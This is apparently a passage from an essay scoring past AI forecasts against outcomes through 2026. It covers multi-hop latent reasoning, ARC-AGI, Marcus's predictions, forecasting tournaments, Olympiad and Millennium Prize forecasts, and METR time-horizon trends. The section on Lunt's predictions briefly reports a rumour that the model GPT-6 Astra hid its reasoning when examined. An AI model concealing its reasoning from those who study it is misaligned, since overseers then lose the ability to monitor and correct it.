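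Opus 4.5 didn't need examples for the easier question, which it answered correctly every time without them. On the similar sums, it scored 64.7% with neither examples nor repetition, and 84.7% when the prompt only repeated the question five times. Gao's rules don't forbid repetition, which helped almost as much as examples and repetition together.

Gao set a harder standard in the market's comments. He wanted accuracy close to the chance of knowing the facts multiplied by the chance of adding correctly, which is about 98% if each is 99%. He would accept 96%, but thought 70% would mean something was wrong. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts in Greenblatt's related n-hop dataset, so about 85% on sums of two facts falls well short. Greenblatt replied, correctly, that some of the similar questions are bound to be harder than the original. But Gao had said he wanted to know whether models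 could combine arbitrary simple facts, and that easily found failures would be an argument for No.

Models met the literal test for the easier question in time, though they did not combine facts as reliably as they recalled them. The result on the harder question is weaker because only Gemini succeeded, and it succeeded often only with filler tokens. Without them, its accuracy was 20%.

Gao had still not resolved the market in September 2026, when it stood at 68%. By then a newer model had made the original hypothesis look much worse. Rohan Subramani gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 prompts to answer immediately, and checked that neither had used any reasoning tokens. Several prompts were progressively longer versions of one question. The shortest version takes the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after and asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters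 in his surname. The others replace "Belgrade" with a description.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The models Greenblatt tested had all been at or near chance on four hops. Subramani wrote many of the questions, so Astra can't have memorized those, though it might sometimes skip a step.

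*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar jump on a much broader set of tasks. Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The same team had earlier expected models to reach seven minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra scored close to the maximum on the test suite.

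Astra came too late to affect the market, and it might not have qualified. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer and is unsure whether Gao's rules would allow that design. The rules were meant to cover models much like those of 2023 with more computing power and data. Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's gain, because it gives the network several chances to retrieve a fact. OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model. If Subramani is right, Gao was partly right too, because the ability became strong only when the design changed.

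### A sceptic's probabilities

In June 2024 the LessWrong writer eggsyntax asked whether language models were capable of general reasoning, meaning careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations. Their failures on scheduling problems, ARC-AGI puzzles, and disguised versions of Blocksworld suggested that they might not be. Eggsyntax argued that if the limitation was real and more computing power would not remove it, AGI was at least one major breakthrough away.

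Another explanation was that models could reason but made small errors that added up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task only about 46% of the time, and larger models should do better because each step would be more reliable. The disguised block puzzles were the best evidence against this explanation, since even the largest models solved almost none of them. But the evidence was imperfect because some of the disguises used phrases such as one object "feasting" another, which eggsyntax noted worked against the English the models had learned.

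Four months later, after o1-preview solved about half of the disguised puzzles, eggsyntax published revised estimates in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). "ARC" here means ARC-AGI-1, whose grand prize required a score of 85%.

| Event | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| A language model alone reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% |
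| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

Later events supported the direction of every revision to the estimates. By December 2025 Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, though as a closed model it could not win the grand prize. That model came out in the same year as GPT-5, so the forecast for that generation probably came true. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so the forecast for its generation can safely be counted as correct. For these two forecasts, revising the probabilities lowered the average Brier score from 0.11 to 0.04.

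The revision to 100% is more debatable. Commenters pointed out that o1's underlying network was probably no larger than those of its predecessors. Its gains came from a new kind of training and from more computation when answering, so they don't show that scale alone would have solved the puzzles. A sceptic could reasonably say that a breakthrough was needed and that it arrived within three months. If so, the need for a breakthrough was no reason to expect a long wait.

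The forecast about original research can't be scored properly because eggsyntax openly left it undefined. The evidence so far points towards Yes. METR's assessment of Anthropic in late 2026, for instance, found that AI probably caused most of the company's recent speed-up.

In December 2025, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all of the most persuasive sceptical evidence had stopped applying to leading models within four months. When sceptics named a missing ability, the next generation usually had it. But eggsyntax still considered the question open. In follow-up experiments, models could work out the rules of small, invented scientific domains, but only up to some level of complexity and not very reliably.

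### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Gary Marcus made seven short predictions for 2024 and later scored himself seven out of seven. He then asked a critic to assess them, and the critic gave him 3.25, adding that four was arguable but five would be hard to justify.

| Prediction | Critic's score |
|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
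| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 |

They mostly agreed about what had happened. Their scores differ by 3.75 points because they read the predictions differently, most of all the one about a massive advance.

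Marcus took the words in brackets as the test. He said that almost everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that he had taken a risk by predicting otherwise. Market prices support this, since traders in January 2024 gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before 2025. It did not, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.58, and Marcus deserves credit for disagreeing.

The critic judged the prediction by its main clause. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and announced o3 that December, and the critic considered reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer. Taylor thought Marcus was approximately right about ordinary models, but that "massive" fairly described o1 and o3. Others in the discussion doubted that reasoning models mattered that much. One also pointed out that the o3 announced in December was a different model from the one OpenAI released in 2025, so at the end of 2024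 outsiders could judge it only by benchmark scores.

o1's jump on Epoch AI's capability index was real but modest, which gives some support to both sides. The faster growth that followed mattered more, but nobody could have measured it by the end of 2024. Marcus's prediction about a product was right, but it was wrong to treat it as evidence that reasoning had stalled.

The other disputes have less to do with reasoning:

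- **Number of models.** The critic counted more than 20 models trained with about as much computation as GPT-4, from over ten companies. Marcus answered that there had been only about two when he made the prediction and that people were surprised he expected so many. He was right about the direction but not the number.
- **Adoption.** The critic saw one of the fastest adoptions of any technology in US history. Marcus replied that companies had tried AI without getting the returns they expected, and that a trial is not adoption. Surveys showed business use growing by 38% to 78% a year, but a growth rate doesn't reveal how many firms use a tool seriously or will keep it.
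- **Profits.** The critic included Nvidia, whose chips power most AI systems and which earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on their operations. Marcus objected that this was an invented definition. But if only the model developers count, his prediction still has a problem, since the leading ones were spending more than they earned.

Marcus gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. Giving him full credit for GPT-5 would raise the critic's total to 4.25. The remaining gap comes from words such as "modest", which Marcus and the critic could each define after the fact.

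### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's next major forecast had a clearer test. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks, which they drew up together, include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

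The stakes favour Marcus. If p is the chance that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage only 17%, which made Brundage's expected loss about $16,000. With these stakes, Marcus could accept the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed, so accepting it is weak evidence of his own beliefs.

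A panel chosen by Marcus and Brundage will judge the result. The two men allow a system to be tailored somewhat to a task, but they don't allow ten completely separate systems, because they want to test whether AI is general.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) also made a shorter-term forecast about the same tasks. He predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved by then. This forecast, listed in *2025 in AI predictions*, was the only complete success among the 15 counted earlier from Taylor's collections.

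Marcus's forecast that no AI would solve more than four of the tasks in 2025 was not especially bold. A market listed alongside Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave only a 28% chance that one would, so it already favored Marcus. One year is also a short time to test a claim about lasting limits. The bet with Brundage gives models two more years, but he needs eight tasks to win. The 2025 forecast would have failed if one system had solved five.

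### Forecasts that are still open

In a March 2025 "bear case" for AI progress, Thane Ruthenis expected that no known method would be enough to reach AGI and that the benefits of reinforcement learning would not extend far beyond subjects where answers are easy to check. Ruthenis also thought longer chains of thought would probably not lead to mathematics being solved.

The forecast's claim about mathematics has fared worst. Mathematics as a whole isn't solved, but 20 months later Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the forecast. The claim about easily checked subjects has fared better, since the speed-up after 2024 has been clearest in mathematics and programming. Nobody can yet settle the claim about AGI.

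Some sceptical forecasts are harder to settle because they contain an exception. One commenter on Taylor's 2023 collection predicted what AI would not do without a breakthrough substantially more significant than the transformer. The commenter was 80% confident that AI would not invent new things in science and technology roughly as people do, and 75% confident that executives would not routinely use it as a full adviser on strategy. Even if AI does these things, the commenter can still be right if reinforcement learning or some later advance counts as a large enough breakthrough. The commenter was also 65% confident that AI would not win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on only about as many problems as a human contestant sees. A gold medal won after training on far more mathematics would not refute that forecast.

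In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor G. Lunt predicted that people would broadly acknowledge that language models were plateauing and would be discussing what should replace them. So far the opposite has happened. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. This verdict is provisional because the forecast period has about a year left, but a plateau would have to become obvious in that time for the prediction to come true.

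Lunt also predicted that models would still reason in text rather than in "neuralese", a nickname for latent reasoning. Models do still write chains of thought, so the prediction is correct for now, but Astra makes it less secure. Rumours were circulating that Astra hid its reasoning when the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka examined its looped design, though he questions whether looping has anything to do with that. Looping lets the network do more computation before writing the next word, but it doesn't replace the written chain of thought. If a model can solve half-hour problems without writing anything down, only part of its reasoning is in text.

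Lunt also predicted some advances. AI would stay on task much longer without supervision, which has already happened, and would beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027. Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a step toward the second, but that benchmark uses small puzzle games built for it, while a commercial game can take a person dozens of hours.

Other items on the list have no agreed test. Lunt predicted that AI still wouldn't tell novel funny jokes, write clever prose or come up with great business ideas. In December 2027, two readers could disagree about whether the same joke was funny, much as Marcus and his critic disagreed about "modest". A better test would be to have an audience rate a model's jokes alongside new ones by professional comedians, without knowing who wrote which.

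## How accurate were markets, tournaments and surveys?

Taylor's collections include only people who chose to make public predictions. Tournaments, surveys and prediction markets reduce this problem because many people answer the same questions, whether or not they expect anything dramatic. Their forecasts are also numerical, which makes the size of an error easier to measure.

### Competition mathematics

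In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The pooled forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% at the end of that month.

The forecasters came closer on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests whether a network can recognize images altered to fool it.

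MATH was only a few months old in August 2021, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend. The benchmark's creators had also written that larger models would probably not be enough and that the field would need new algorithms. Minerva did what many people thought would require a new idea, with fairly simple changes to an ordinary language model. Google trained an existing transformer further on scientific text, had it write out its working, and got its best score by taking the most common of many answers.

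### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

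| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, although Minerva's result was public for most of the tournament. The experts did better on all four questions. Each outcome alone favours their forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together the outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but better language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

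The experts' advantage also disappeared across all 38 questions, which included other subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts' knowledge of AI may have helped them forecast it, or they may simply have been more optimistic about a technology that then did well.

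Later surveys suggest superforecasters have changed their minds. In 2025 their median forecast for AI solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030 was almost the same as the experts'. By spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Gold at the Olympiad

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects sudden leaps in ability, gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress, gave 8%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which gave Yudkowsky a Brier score of about 0.71 and Christiano one of about 0.85.

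The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. If this question were a fair test of the two forecasters' disagreement about AI progress, someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should have raised Yudkowsky's chance to about two-thirds. It's a weak test, because both thought a gold medal unlikely and steady improvement could also have produced one.

The best systems scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. If the cutoff had been one point higher, Christiano's Brier score would have been 0.006 and Yudkowsky's 0.026, and the same performance would have counted as evidence for Christiano. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. In 2025 the models all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

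### A market on long sums

Another market concerned something close to internal logical structure. A person who understands column addition can add numbers of any length, and traders on Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic* bet on whether a language model could do the same by 2026. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits would count if it could then add 100-digit numbers, even if it could do no other arithmetic.

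Traders disagreed about what would satisfy the question. Some thought earlier research had already done so with an encoding that gave the network each digit's place in its number. Others objected that the encoding did part of the generalizing. The market's creator accepted the encoding but rejected the result, because the researchers had trained small transformers on narrow tasks rather than a language model. Traders offered to bet at prices from 28% to 50%, and one remarked that people were betting only on which interpretation the creator would accept.

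The market resolved to Yes on 6 January 2026. Its creator had given Claude Opus 100-digit numbers, which it handled without trouble, and argued that Anthropic was unlikely to have trained it extensively on such sums because that would waste a lot of money. The market's prices would give Brier scores between 0.25 and 0.52.

That resolution is weak evidence of a general rule inside the network. Nobody checked the training data, and one trader thought a rival model, GPT-5.2, had trained extensively on long sums. The creator also allowed models to write out their reasoning, so Claude could work through the sum digit by digit in text. Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to use different methods for numbers of different lengths, so a correct sum may not always come from one rule.

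### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

In late 2024 the forecasting organization Sage asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Its AI 2025 survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public attention to AI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who has since joined METR, entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and graded them a year later.

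Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which the best score was about 2% when she made her forecast. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. Anyone who entered the survey after that announcement would have found the FrontierMath question much easier.

Cotra's largest error was in her revenue forecast. The survey put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times 12) at about $4.5 billion in 2024. She predicted about $17 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

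Some of that error may have come from the survey's starting figure. Cotra mentions a friend's estimate that revenue in 2024 was already about $6.4 billion. If so, she was mostly right about growth, since multiplying that figure by her predicted factor of about 3.8 gives $24 billion, which is about 20% too low.

Her results are the opposite of the common belief that people forecasting AI underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical use. But they come from a single participant, whose errors may differ from the group's.

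### A Millennium Prize problem

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. In August and September 2025, the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median answers of the 277 who responded were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

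The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of forecasts were 95% or more, and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

AI did the mathematics within about 14 months of the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If these results count, the panel's 10% forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81.

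But they don't count yet under the panel's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. A journal or other qualifying outlet must publish it, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Neither 2026 solution can meet these conditions by the end of 2027, so the 2027 forecast will almost certainly resolve to No, which would give the experts a Brier score of 0.01.

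Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% was an excellent answer to the question the panel asked, though a terrible forecast of the mathematics itself.

Even the 2030 question could still resolve either way. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute won't award the prize based on computer verification alone, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. The institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI's involvement, came seven years after publication. A similar delay would push the decision on the Riemann hypothesis past 2030.

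Low forecasts could therefore reflect doubts about AI or attention to the question's detailed rules, and the median combines the two. The panelists' written reasons help to separate them. Many of those with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, but others argued that Millennium problems needed deep new concepts that current language models could not supply. Several said that AI would first need a new architecture, and some of them named neurosymbolic systems. Those with high forecasts expected better language models to be enough, especially with proof checkers and human collaborators. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved all three, which closely fits the high forecasters' view.

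Optimists also relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI released its solution about 20 months after the statement, so people who believed Hassabis were nearly right about the problem and the date but wrong about the company.

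The forecasting site Metaculus was also far off, even one week before the Riemann proof, when it projected a proof for about 2035. In July its projection had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many participants don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but they were not close to 2026.

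The proof then moved other markets sharply. On a real-money market, the chance that someone would settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but thinks the old price was too low. A price that rises tenfold after one proof in a different area of mathematics can't have been a precise measure of what traders knew.

### Extending METR's trend

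The simplest way to forecast a measured quantity is to extrapolate its past growth. METR's time horizons allow a test of this method. In 2025, Julian Schrittwieser predicted that AI models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By that measure, the forecast came true about four months early.

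The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been below eight hours. METR's old test set had only 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Schrittwieser's forecast also looks less successful at a stricter standard. Few employers would say that a worker who fails half the time can work unsupervised. At an 80% success rate, the best model METR had measured by 8 May 2026 managed tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes. This time horizon doesn't measure how long the model works on its own. METR explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

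In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer period. Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of 170 days, between the latest rate and the historical one.

GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If growth continues with a doubling time of d days, the horizon after t days is

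h(t) = 137 minutes × 2^(t/d)

The next table uses this formula to extend GPT-5's horizon by 470 days, to 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest results.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run rate, as Greenblatt gave it | 11 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's forecast | 16 hours |
| 135 days | Rate during 2025 | 26 hours |
| 110 days | METR's estimate in November 2026 | 44 hours |

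Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, so Greenblatt's rate gave a figure about 40% too low. Extending the 2025 rate would have come very close, though partly by luck. METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and an hour on these may not be equivalent to an hour on the old ones.

The choice of starting rate matters more than the formula. In January, Cotra reasoned that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that this was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

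Cotra's January forecast looks better so far, since 27 hours is much closer to 24 than to 100. The comparison isn't final, because the year has a few weeks left and the tasks have changed. Cotra said that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, but she still moved her forecast a long way because the model had already solved most of the longest tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

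These forecasts were close to an extrapolation of METR's long-run trend. The 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. Extending 1.5 hours to the end of December gives 3.7 hours at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, or 5.8 hours at the faster doubling time since 2023, 131 days. The experts may not have made this calculation, but their median is consistent with assuming that the recent speed-up was temporary.

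### Did trends beat judgement?

The 2022 tournament offers the broadest comparison because its questions covered many subjects. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. It showed weak signs of beating the no-change program, but none of beating the trend program.

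The tournament's questions gave both programs an advantage, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a good forecast on such questions, but it would have been a very bad one for MATH. Where AI improves quickly but steadily, as on METR's tasks, extending the trend has worked fairly well, and recent rates have worked better than long-run ones.

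Trend extension fails when there is no trend yet or when a new method breaks it. It could not have predicted Minerva's score on MATH from a few months of results, and it would not have predicted the rise from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath or the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These cases matter most for forecasting a breakthrough, and judgement did poorly on them too.

Pooled forecasts of AI's progress on mathematics and language benchmarks have mostly been too low. Taylor's collections show the opposite pattern, but the two findings are compatible because a panel's median gives little weight to its most optimistic members. Careful forecasters can also expect too much on benchmarks, as Cotra did for 2025, even though progress that year was fast.

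There is much less evidence about real-world effects. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture about 60 times as much as the machines actually did. People can evidently underestimate AI progress on benchmarks and overestimate how fast industry adopts other technologies. But Cotra's forecast of AI revenue, the only one here about AI in business, was too low.

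Forecasts of driverless-car use in 2027 will provide a better test, because they directly compare expert judgement with a trend on a question about use rather than ability. Experts on the institute's panel predicted that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in the United States that year. Mayland predicted 2.2%, which is the late-2024 share of 0.27% doubled three times. The panel also predicted that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level.

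The record is less informative than the number of forecasts suggests, because several of them cover the same events. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament both predicted MATH scores. The tournament, Christiano and Yudkowsky all forecast the same Olympiad medal, and the Metaculus projection and the panel's Millennium forecast both concern AI's mathematical progress in 2026. There were, on a generous count, three separate surprises: larger models that wrote out their working in 2022, reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and the mathematical proofs of 2026. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would still be too low one time in eight.
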